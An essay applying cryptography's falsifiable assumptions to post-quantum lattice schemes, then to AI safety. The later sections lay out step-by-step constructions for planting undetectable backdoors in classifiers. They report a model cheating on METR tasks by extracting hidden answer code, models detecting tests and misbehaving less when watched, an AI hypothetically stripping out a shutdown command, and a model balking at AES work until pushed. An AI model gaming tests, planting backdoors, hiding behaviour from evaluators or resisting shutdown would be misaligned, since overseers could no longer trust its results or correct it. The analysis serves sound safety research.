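SIKE's assumption was falsifiable, but it took eleven years for anyone to show that it was false. A good challenge lets attackers prove that they have solved it, but it may remain unsolved because it is hard or because few people have tried. Cryptographers therefore also ask whether an assumption is well studied, and they usually answer with a number of years.

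Lattice assumptions are a good test of that habit. LWE dates from 2005, and two standards NIST published in 2024 depend on a structured version of it. ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber, lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. According to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*, most of the traffic the company handled by mid-2026 already used ML-KEM. That year, researchers began using AI systems to search for attacks, and several settled estimates changed within months.

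### From the hardest lattice to a random one

A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. For example, the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice with basis (17, 0) and (5, 1) is (17, 0) − 3·(5, 1) = (2, −3). Finding such a vector is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best known algorithms take exponential time even to get within a modest factor of the shortest length. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026), a survey of post-quantum assumptions, estimates about 2^(0.292d) steps in dimension d for a classical method and 2^(0.257d) for a quantum one.

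In 1996 Miklós Ajtai linked this problem to the short integer solution problem (SIS). He showed that anyone who can solve random SIS instances can find short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest. In its modern form, the reduction takes an arbitrary lattice in n dimensions, with a basis of long vectors, and works as follows:

1. Draw a short random vector y from a bell-shaped distribution that is just wide enough for the next step.
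2. Shift y by lattice points until it lies in the cell that the basis vectors span. Its position there is almost uniform. Cut the cell into q slices along each basis vector, which gives q^n boxes, and note the label of the box that contains the point. The label is a list of n numbers between 0 and q − 1.
3. Repeat this many times. Whatever the lattice was, the labels are random vectors modulo q, so they form a random SIS instance. The SIS solver returns small coefficients with which the labels add up to zero modulo q.
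4. Subtract from each y its offset within its box, and add up the results with the same coefficients. The sum is a lattice vector, and it is short because the vectors, offsets and coefficients are all small.

A one-dimensional case shows why step 4 gives a lattice vector. Let the lattice be the multiples of 20 and let q = 5, so each box is 4 wide. The number 9 lies in box 2 at offset 1, and 14 lies in box 3 at offset 2. The labels add up to 5, which is zero modulo 5, so subtracting the offsets and adding the results gives a lattice point, (9 − 1) + (14 − 2) = 20.

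Regev proved a similar result for LWE, with a reduction that runs partly on a quantum computer. Fernandez notes that later classical reductions cover some parameters. These results mean that random SIS and LWE instances are hard if any lattice is hard in the relevant sense. Factoring has no such guarantee, so a key generator might mostly pick easy instances of a hard problem.

However, nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard, even in the worst case. The reductions apply only to approximate versions of these problems, which theorists do not expect to be NP-hard. The reductions also lose so much efficiency that designers ignore them when choosing key sizes and instead rely on how much computation the best known attacks need.

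A link between random and worst-case instances does not guarantee that either kind is hard, as discrete logarithms in fields with 2^n elements show. Within one such field, the re-randomising trick from Naor's challenge makes every instance as easy as an average one. In 1984 Don Coppersmith published an algorithm for these fields whose running time had a cube root in the exponent, like the best factoring algorithms, and nobody improved on that exponent for almost thirty years. Antoine Joux did in 2013, and a few months later Joux, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé found an algorithm that solves average and worst-case instances alike in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n).

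### What structure buys

Plain LWE is bulky because each equation needs its own list of random coefficients. Ring-LWE saves space by replacing numbers with polynomials. These multiply as usual, except that x^n counts as −1. When n is a power of two, as it normally is, the polynomials form a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n.

For example, suppose n = 2, arithmetic is modulo 17, and the secret is 3 + 5x. Multiplying the secret by the public polynomial 2 + 7x gives 6 + 31x + 35x², which reduces to 5 + 14x because x² = −1. The user adds the small error 1 − x and publishes the result, 6 + 13x. Its coefficients give two LWE equations, 2s − 7t ≈ 6 and 7s + 2t ≈ 13, for the secret (s, t) = (3, 5). Up to sign, both equations use only the coefficients 2 and 7. In general, n equations need only n random numbers instead of n².

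Module-LWE is a compromise between plain LWE and Ring-LWE. The secret consists of k polynomials with n coefficients each, and each equation multiplies them by k public polynomials and adds the results. The number k is the *rank*. Setting k = 1 gives Ring-LWE, and setting n = 1 gives plain LWE. ML-KEM always uses n = 256 and raises k from 2 to 4 for higher security. At k = 2, its public matrix is built from 1,024 random numbers, while plain LWE with a secret of the same length would need 262,144.

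The savings matter on the internet. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for a key exchange with the middle size of ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes for a modern elliptic curve. FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE, needs about 31,000 bytes at a comparable security level.

Structure weakens the worst-case guarantee, however, because the reductions for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE start from lattices with the same algebraic structure, and the guarantee is weaker if those lattices are easier than others. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers found signs that some of them are easier. Fernandez describes quantum algorithms that broke schemes based on finding a single short element that generates a structured lattice. Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski then extended the approach to all ideal lattices of cyclotomic rings, the kind of lattice behind Ring-LWE. But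 the vectors found this way can be longer than the shortest by a factor that grows almost like 2^(√n), whereas Ring-LWE depends on polynomial factors.

The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes Kyber's official security analysis as stating that the best known attacks on its underlying problem did not use the lattice's structure. Designers therefore estimated security as if the structure were absent. The statement was accurate for published attacks, but by relying on it the designers also assumed that the best future attack would ignore the structure.

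### Quantum attacks that nobody can run

In 2002 Regev found another way a quantum computer might attack lattices. He reduced a lattice problem to the *dihedral coset problem*, in which the solver receives quantum states that each hold two values at once, x and x + s. The secret s is the same in every state, while x is unknown and chosen at random for each one. For example, if s = 5, x = 12 and addition is modulo 17, the state holds 12 and 0. Measuring the state gives one of these values at random, from which the solver learns nothing about s, so it has to combine many states before measuring.

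Greg Kuperberg's algorithm for this problem takes about 2^(√log N) steps for a modulus N, which is subexponential in log N. But in Regev's reduction, log N grows like the square of the lattice dimension n, so the algorithm takes 2^O(n) steps. Fernandez concludes that this gives no established advantage over classical attacks.

Faster algorithms exist for the vector dihedral coset problem, where the secret is a list of n numbers, when the modulus q has a convenient form. In 2025 Shi Bai and colleagues gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm for moduli that are powers of two. It also works for the extrapolated version of the problem, where each state holds more than two values. The extrapolated version is equivalent to LWE as long as the solver receives only polynomially many states. Their algorithm needs quasi-polynomially many, more than the known reduction from LWE can supply. Gupte (2026), in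 *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem*, extended the method to every modulus with only small prime factors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the main result in a conversation in July 2026. Gupte states that the result gives no new attack on LWE in any regime, because the extended algorithm also needs more states than the reduction can supply.

Bolder claims have failed. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE when the errors are small enough relative to the modulus. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step, and Chen reported it and withdrew the claim on 18 April. Fernandez says even a correct version would not have applied to any deployed parameters. A repair proposed in September 2025 depends on the algorithm somehow receiving side information, and Daniel Apon published a rebuttal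 the following month.

On 6 August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for the dihedral coset problem itself. People took the claim seriously because Simon's 1994 algorithm had inspired Shor's. Within days Apon found a gap in the proof of one lemma, and someone posted a one-page counterexample. On 15 August Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry published a proof that the new algorithm retains too little information after its third step to recover the secret. They had their main bound checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

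Simon has not withdrawn the claim, and argued in a revision dated 7 October that these critics had mispredicted the output because the algorithm keeps only the groups of states that pass a certain measurement. Fernandez replies that such a selection cannot help enough. If a group passes with non-negligible probability, the selection can raise an exponentially small advantage by at most a polynomial factor, which leaves it negligible.

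These cases also show a limit of falsifiability. A challenger can check whether a quantum attacker has broken LWE, but nobody has a machine that could run such an attack at any interesting size. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits told the Wall Street Journal, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, that findings of this kind are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist. People have to read the proofs instead, which they did quickly for Chen and Simon. A claim by less famous researchers might have waited much longer for readers.

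### Schemes that failed late in their review

Classical attacks on candidate standards are much easier to confirm. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and the signer knows a hidden structure that makes them easy to solve. Rainbow was a finalist in NIST's contest when Ward Beullens broke it in 2022. He found that, at the smallest parameters, a random guess has about a one in sixteen chance of producing extra linear equations that a hidden vector must satisfy. These eliminate enough unknowns to make the rest solvable. Fernandez reports that recovering a key takes an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

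HAWK was a younger lattice signature scheme that did not rely on LWE. Its public key describes a disguised copy of a simple grid, and an attacker has to undo the disguise, a task called the lattice isomorphism problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found after HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

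The attack depends on a lattice symmetry called an automorphism, a transformation that maps the lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does for a square grid. Every lattice has a trivial automorphism that reverses all its vectors. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could attack the scheme by efficiently finding a suitable nontrivial automorphism, but had left open whether HAWK's lattice had one. The model found that it did. As with Kani's theorem and SIKE, attackers could already have learned from the literature what would be useful, but nobody had finished the search.

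The attack still takes exponential time, but it reduces the work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small set of challenge parameters, from about 2^64 to 2^38 steps. For the two larger sizes, The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's estimates fell from 2^150 to 2^108 gates and from 2^288 to 2^182. Both new estimates are well below NIST's targets for the corresponding security levels, about 2^143 and 2^272, although nobody can break either size in practice.

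Designers could restore the security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would then have little to offer. Cloudflare gives 1,579 bytes for a HAWK-512 public key and signature together, against 3,732 for ML-DSA-44, and doubling the HAWK figure gives almost 3,200. The submission team withdrew the scheme.

The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices. One of the model's parallel agents rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, while another pursued it and found that it worked. If a human specialist had once dismissed the same idea, there would be no record of it.

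Attacks can improve even against a scheme with a much longer history. Robert McEliece proposed his encryption scheme, which hides a structured error-correcting code, in 1978, and cautious designers have long recommended it because of its age. Fernandez reports that attacks on the code's structure began to improve in 2024 and by 2026 had led to estimates of 2^89 to 2^128 operations for one main stage of a key recovery, depending on the parameters and cost model. These estimates rely on heuristics tested only on small keys, so they may be too low. But the German security agency BSI thought them serious enough to advise against new deployments.

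### A quasi-polynomial attack on module lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by unreleased Claude models. The main one contains a quantum algorithm that does exploit the structure. The fullest independent account, published the same day, is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) lists Kalai, Boneh, Vaikuntanathan and the lattice specialist Chris Peikert among the members. Anthropic had shown its results to several of them on 16 November.

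The algorithm attacks certain problems in module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. For modules of rank k over rings of degree n, its running time is about n^(poly(k)·log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. When k is fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in n, like the running time of the 2013 attack on discrete logarithms. All earlier attacks on these problems at the relevant approximation factors took far longer as n grew.

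An attack can be much faster in theory but useless in practice, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, for some fixed rank and degree n, a new method takes 2^(16·(log n)²) steps, with logarithms to base 2, and an older one takes 2^(n/4). At n = 256 the new method needs 2^1024 steps and the old one 2^64. At n = 16,384 the new method needs 2^3136 and the old one 2^4096. The new method becomes faster only when n reaches around ten thousand. Ryan (2026) says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that standardised lattice schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

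ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing the rank k while keeping n at 256. The rank appears in the exponent of the attack's running time, so each increase makes the attack much slower. A designer who had chosen Ring-LWE and relied on larger rings for more security would have gained much less of it against quantum attackers than expected.

CIRG estimated the computation needed to attack the smallest versions of the two standards and called it "galactic". Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. Some news pages lost the superscript and printed 21000. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) presented the figure as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but in the group's statement it is a number of operations. The group concluded that the attack falls far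 short of compromising the current standards, to which older attacks are still a greater threat. It expected others to improve the new attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would extend to practical sizes.

Anthropic published computer-checked proofs with the papers. They are written in Lean and cover the main claims, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Nobody can run the attack, but the proofs largely make up for this because a computer, rather than a human reader, has checked each step. People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Matthew Green makes this point in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, a Cryptography Engineering post about the company's July results. He contrasts such proofs with the HAWK attack, which anyone can check by running the code to see whether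 it recovers a key.

By contrast, the other three papers support unstructured lattice assumptions. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says that the collection shows how solving one lattice problem can help solve another and refines estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links can strengthen an assumption, because breaking it would also solve other problems that have resisted attack. CIRG wrote that the findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured schemes. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on those schemes and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. The group regarded this as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices.

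Separate work has made progress on classical attacks against structured lattices. CIRG mentions recent attacks that run in slightly subexponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Anthropic said that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Both judgements seem reasonable. The concrete estimates for the standards have not changed, because the attacks they are based on still require the least computation. But Kyber's designers could once point out that nobody had used the structure to attack such problems more efficiently, and that argument is now weaker.

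The practical advice barely changed. CIRG recommended continuing to replace RSA and elliptic curves, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also suggested using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Ryan advised current users to do nothing for now, since a hurried change of keys or algorithms risks mistakes. NIST had made no statement by 1 December. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that by 4 December, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were among the companies that had joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography.

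The main complaint was about the rumours that spread before publication. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asking why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders to reassure the public.

### Counting effort instead of years

A simple model shows how much confidence a record of failed attacks can justify. Suppose each unit of effort has the same unknown chance of producing a break, and an observer starts with no opinion about that chance. If an assumption has survived E units of effort, the probability that the next x units will break it is x/(E + x). After two years of steady review, the chance of a break in the next year is one in three, and after twenty years it is one in 21.

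The model is too pessimistic about true assumptions, which no amount of effort will break. It is still useful because E measures effort, and years are often a poor measure of effort, as they were with SIKE. If AI systems put as much effort into an assumption next year as people did in the past twenty, x equals E and the chance of a break rises from one in 21 to one in two. The chance rises because the prediction covers much more searching, while the evidence from the past stays the same.

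Anthropic's July results give some idea of how much human researchers had not yet found. The table shows the changes the company reported, though it had not yet published full details for LEA and Serpent, two other block ciphers. Researchers often measure a cipher's safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one.

| Target | Best earlier attack | With Claude Mythos Preview |
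|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | about 2^64 steps | about 2^38 steps |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 plaintext pairs and 2^86 work | under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over 2^70 plaintext pairs and 2^90 decryptions | practical key recovery |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^105 chosen plaintexts | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| SHA-1, Salsa20 and Poseidon | various | less than 10 times better |

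The search gained least on some of the most heavily studied designs, AES and SHA-1, and much more on HAWK and LEA. The HAWK and AES attacks cost about the same to find. This suggests that intensive human study leaves much less for a machine to find, at least for a model of that generation. Serpent's result also fits a measure based on effort better than one based on age, because Serpent is older than the AES standard but presumably received less attention after losing the competition that AES won. The comparison is rough, because a factor of 200 means different things on different targets and Anthropic chose which results to report.

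A strong reputation is supposed to summarise past attacks, but it can also discourage new ones. In the first runs on AES, the model would not work on the problem, and its messages described AES as the most studied block cipher, with nothing easy left to find. The researcher had to tell it repeatedly to keep looking for something new. Human cryptanalysts have better reasons to avoid a famous target because they have careers to consider, so the number of serious attacks may grow more slowly than an assumption's fame.

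One break should also lower trust in other assumptions somewhat, even if the attack does not transfer. Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK all failed after several rounds in NIST's contests, so each break is evidence of how much those rounds can miss. A defender of ML-KEM can reply that NIST selected it partly because it had received more attention. Trust should fall further where two assumptions share mathematics, as HAWK and ML-KEM do by using the same family of rings. Anthropic correctly said in July that its attack on HAWK did not extend to other lattice schemes, but someone who still became more suspicious of those rings would have been less surprised in November.

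Most failed attacks leave no public record, so the effort spent on them is hard to measure. Papers such as Martindale and Panny's list of ways not to break SIDH are rare, because researchers get published and advance their careers by finding breaks. CIRG asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which cryptosystems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Laboratories could do this more easily than human researchers can, since their AI systems already log every attempt and the resources it used. Readers would still need to interpret these records carefully, because a thousand runs of one model may repeat the same few ideas, and models trained on the published literature may miss the same attacks it does. Anthropic's report that it found no better attack on unstructured lattices would be stronger evidence if readers knew whether the company had spent sixty hours or a year on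 the search.

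## What a falsifiable assumption about an AI system would have to state

Secure systems also fail for reasons unrelated to hard mathematical problems. A smart card can leak its key through the amount of power it uses, and a person can approve a payment without reading it, so Naor wanted falsifiable assumptions about devices and human users too. The Bluetooth procedure, for example, needs an assumption such as "an owner who sees two different six-digit codes will confirm a match at most once in a hundred attempts", which researchers could test on volunteers.

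AI systems raise a similar problem, because nobody can yet derive their behaviour from their design. *A perspective on AI safety*, a short post on applying the methods of cryptography to AI, proposes stating stable observations about large models as explicit assumptions about average or worst cases. Designers would derive guarantees from these assumptions, and attackers would look for cases where the assumptions fail. If a defence broke, people could tell whether the algorithm or the assumption was at fault.

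### A complete example

Naor's assumptions specify a source of random instances, a limit on the adversary and a success probability ε. An assumption about AI behaviour must also specify which system it covers and how a referee recognises a failure.

Suppose that a bank uses an AI model to answer customers' emails, and that the model's instructions contain a 12-digit access code it must not reveal. A complete assumption could have these parts:

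- The system is one file of weights, the numbers that training sets. The bank publishes the file's hash and fixes the instructions and settings. The system keeps no memory between emails.
- A public program draws the inputs. Each input is a random email from an archive of past customer emails, together with a fresh random code.
- The adversary has the weights and 100,000 hours of GPU time, and may add up to 100 words to each email.
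- A failure occurs if the adversary reads the reply and then names the code. The referee only has to compare two numbers.
- The failure rate ε is one in a million.

The assumption is that no adversary within these limits succeeds with probability above ε. Blind guessing works once in 10^12 attempts, so it does not matter here. Because the adversary names the code, the referee also need not recognise every disguise. For example, if the reply hides the code in the first letters of its sentences, an adversary who arranged this can read it. The assumption has an efficient referee, so it is falsifiable under the game-based definition. The bank can test any claimed attack on fresh emails and codes.

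### Rare, hard to find, or absent

The bank's claim that its system "does not leak codes" could mean that leaks are rare on typical emails, that they are hard to cause, or that no email causes one.

The claim that leaks are rare involves no adversary. To refute it, testers have to show that the leak rate on random emails is above ε, and one leak is not enough. If ε is one in a million, a system leaking at exactly that rate would produce three leaks on average in three million emails, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven leaks would therefore be good evidence against the claim.

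The example assumes that leaks are hard to cause. An adversary can refute this by finding words that work, but the assumption is difficult to state for a single fixed system. As with Rogaway's fixed hash function, if some sequence of 100 words makes the system leak, a tiny program that prints those words exists, and the assumption is false even if nobody ever finds the program. The random emails and codes do not help, because the same words may work on all of them. The system itself would have to be random, so the assumption would have to be about a training method, and testing it would require training many new models. Otherwise, the assumption can only mean that nobody knows how to find such words, and the evidence for it is a record of failed attempts.

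A single email can refute the claim that no email causes a leak. But the claim needs a threshold, because language models choose words partly at random and almost any reply has a tiny chance of appearing. The bank could say that no email makes the system leak more than once in a thousand attempts. Anyone can check a counterexample by sending the same email repeatedly.

Confirming that no such email exists is much harder. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 ways to add 100 words. A general shortcut is unlikely, because deciding whether any input makes a given neural network output 1 is NP-hard, as Aaronson points out in *Theory and AI Alignment*.

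Paul Christiano, formerly of the Alignment Research Center, has conjectured that a short certificate exists in one idealised case. The case concerns a network with 2n input bits and n outputs, where an input is bad if it makes every output negative. If the network behaves randomly, each input is bad with probability about 2^−n, so about 2^n of the 2^(2n) inputs are bad, and having none would be an extraordinary coincidence. Under the conjecture, every network with no bad inputs has an efficiently checkable certificate that distinguishes it from a random one with, say, 99% confidence. Aaronson is sceptical because he suspects that such a network would usually lack bad inputs for some inscrutable reason. He and John Dunbar have worked out for which random networks the question makes sense, but the conjecture remains open.

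### Three million clean trials

If a system fails on a fraction ε of typical inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials is (1 − ε)^N. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the ε for which the formula gives 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/N). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large N this limit is about 3/N.

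To support the claim that ε is at most 10^−6, testers therefore need about three million trials without a failure. If they see one failure in N trials, the upper limit on ε rises to about 4.74/N, so they need about 4.74 million trials. If each trial is a ten-minute task, three million trials take 57 years of machine time, or three weeks on a thousand copies. A large company can afford that, but each further tenfold reduction in ε requires ten times as many trials. Even with ε at 10^−6, a service that handles a billion requests a day could fail a thousand times a day.

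The trials must be independent draws from the stated inputs. Three thousand rewordings of each of a thousand emails do not count as three million trials, because the system may treat all the rewordings alike. The result also depends on how well the referee detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the referee misses half of all failures, the upper limit doubles from 3/N to 6/N.

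The calculation does not cover inputs that an opponent chooses. Suppose the bank's system leaks the code whenever an email contains a certain string of 20 random letters. No customer will type the string by accident, so the system would pass three million trials. The 3/N limit would be correct, but an opponent who knows the string would get the code every time.

### Backdoors that no test finds

A dishonest trainer can deliberately create such a string and make sure nobody else finds it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back. The company wants a hidden way to get any application approved, which it could sell to applicants.

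Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme:

1. The company trains an honest classifier and generates a signing key and a public verification key.
2. It adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each application, such as the least significant digits of the numbers, as a possible signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is valid, the checker takes over and approves the loan. Otherwise the honest classifier decides.
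4. To get an application approved, the company signs it and writes the signature into those digits.

The altered classifier differs from the honest one only on applications with valid signatures. Anyone who finds such an application without the signing key has forged a signature. Seeing some of the company's altered applications does not help, since a secure signature scheme resists forgers who have seen other signatures. The construction works for every training procedure and requires only that one-way functions exist.

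The three claims are not equivalent for this classifier. Wrong approvals through the backdoor are extremely rare on typical applications, and outsiders cannot feasibly find one, but any application can be altered slightly to trigger one. A single short input would refute the claim that the classifier has no backdoor, but finding that input is as hard as forging a signature.

Someone who reads the classifier's code might still notice the signature checker. The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. It uses a network with one hidden layer, where each unit computes the cosine of a random weighted sum of the inputs. Training only decides how to combine the cosines. The company chooses the "random" weights so that adding one secret vector to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the cosine's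 sign and so reverses the decision. No efficient test can distinguish these weights from truly random ones unless it can solve a version of LWE with real numbers, which is hard if lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The company can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random number generator.

Goldwasser and colleagues also concluded that undetectable backdoors would undermine certificates of robustness. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that never change their answer after a small change to the input. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that, for every input, fails on another input very close to it. No efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from a robust one, so the client cannot rely on inspecting the finished classifier.

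### The limits of the theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues' result for people who have the weights covers simple networks, and they called it a proof of concept. Developers normally start from random weights and then adjust every layer, and the researchers left open whether their hidden backdoor could survive that training.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also describes ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. A client who hires a company to train a classifier can supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company trained it correctly, but this works only if the company provides computing power and not expertise. The client can also add random noise to each input and average the classifier's answers over several noisy copies. This removes the effect of changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise, but a company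 that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

A more serious gap is that a backdoor can be undetectable even if outsiders can find failing inputs as good as the key holder's. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether outsiders could do this. For the cosine network, an outsider can efficiently find even better failing inputs than the key holder can, a point they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. So only the signature construction shows failing inputs that are as hard to find as a cryptographic problem is to solve. Aaronson also mentions technical issues with the 2022 paper and says further work is needed to clarify the situation.

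Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks. The first layer must compress the input with a random matrix that training leaves unchanged, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer hides a vector z such that the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z for every input x. Even an observer with unlimited computing power can tell this network from an honest one only slightly better than by guessing. If standard lattice assumptions hold, finding a comparable pair of inputs without z is infeasible. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, and nobody can efficiently find those either. A system can therefore have failures that no feasible search would find, even if nobody planted them, at least when a failure means giving almost the same output for two different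 inputs.

Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to hide backdoors in some language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical, and even the honest models in them must contain obfuscated programs.

Aaronson adds that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Developers might plant one so that a secret command shuts down a dangerous system. A system that could not find the command might still wrap itself in code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown, or train a successor that lacks the command. He regards it as an open problem even to define a backdoor that a system cannot remove without losing useful abilities.

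### Inputs that nobody can draw in advance

A factoring assumption can specify how its inputs are generated because the user's program picks the primes. The bank's archive contains only old emails, and next year's customers may write about new products, paste in text from other AI systems, or change how they write because of the replies they get. A bound from the archive applies to their emails only if the system treats those emails similarly, which is a further assumption.

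Any model from a reputable company will have produced statements during testing that it wants to be helpful and honest. Aaronson sees the whole alignment problem as the question of whether it will act that way on inputs unlike those it was trained on, and there are few theorems about how models behave on such inputs.

### No key size to increase

RSA users who want more security can choose a longer modulus. If factoring is as hard as people believe, a modest increase in the user's work makes the attacker's work enormously greater. The modulus length is the security parameter, Naor's n. AI developers have no comparable parameter. A larger model may fail less often, but no theorem or established trend shows that increasing its size makes it infeasible for an attacker to produce a failure.

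AI systems also keep changing. Factoring is the same problem it was in 1977, so every failed attack since then is evidence that it is hard. But when a developer retrains a model, the assumption about the old weights doesn't formally cover the new ones, and the three million trials have to be repeated. The old results may still be informative if the two versions are similar, but nobody knows how much to rely on them.

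### When the referee is unsure

The bank's referee compares two numbers. For more interesting claims about AI systems, the referee often has to use judgement.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how the cheating counts:

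| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. An assumption that the horizon is below 50 hours would look sound under one rule and false under another. Stating the rule in advance would help, but someone would still have to detect the cheating. Anyone can publish the factors of a number without permission, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

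Some claims about AI systems avoid this problem. A program can check whether a reply contains a certain code, whether a file has changed, or whether a formal proof is valid. But people mostly worry about failures such as deception or sabotage, which are harder to define. If a designer replaces "the system does not deceive users" with a claim that a program can check, the test will have a clear result but may no longer measure deception.

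### Systems that recognise a test

A number is equally hard to factor whether it came from a contest or a bank, but an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a system fails on 1% of the inputs it takes to be real and never on those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in use. If it recognises every test, testers could run three million trials without a failure and learn nothing about how often it fails in use.

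Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In separate experiments with OpenAI's o3, reasoning about being evaluated caused the model to secretly break rules less often. A falling failure rate can therefore mean either that training removed the bad behaviour or that the model became better at hiding it.

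How often a model mentions being tested only partly measures whether it is aware of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the frequency of such mentions in evaluations and in real use, but points out that silence is not evidence that the model is unaware. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. Since silence is weak evidence, METR might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

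Testers could state what they need as a decision assumption that the system, as the adversary, cannot tell test inputs from real ones much better than by guessing. This assumption is falsifiable, and for many current tests it is false. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and found that leading models could distinguish them well above chance. For four open-source models, the probability of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5.

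A test is not misleading merely because the AI system recognises it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on that recognition, and only acting on it changes the measured failure rate.

### Experiments on copies

AI systems notice tests, as Naor's human users do, and nobody can sample their future inputs, as with his mathematical problems. But researchers can run experiments on an AI system that they can't run on a person. They can run millions of identical copies, none of which remembers the others. They can also change one word of an email and keep everything else the same, including the random choices. This lets them test directly whether a cue such as "this is an evaluation" affects what the system does.

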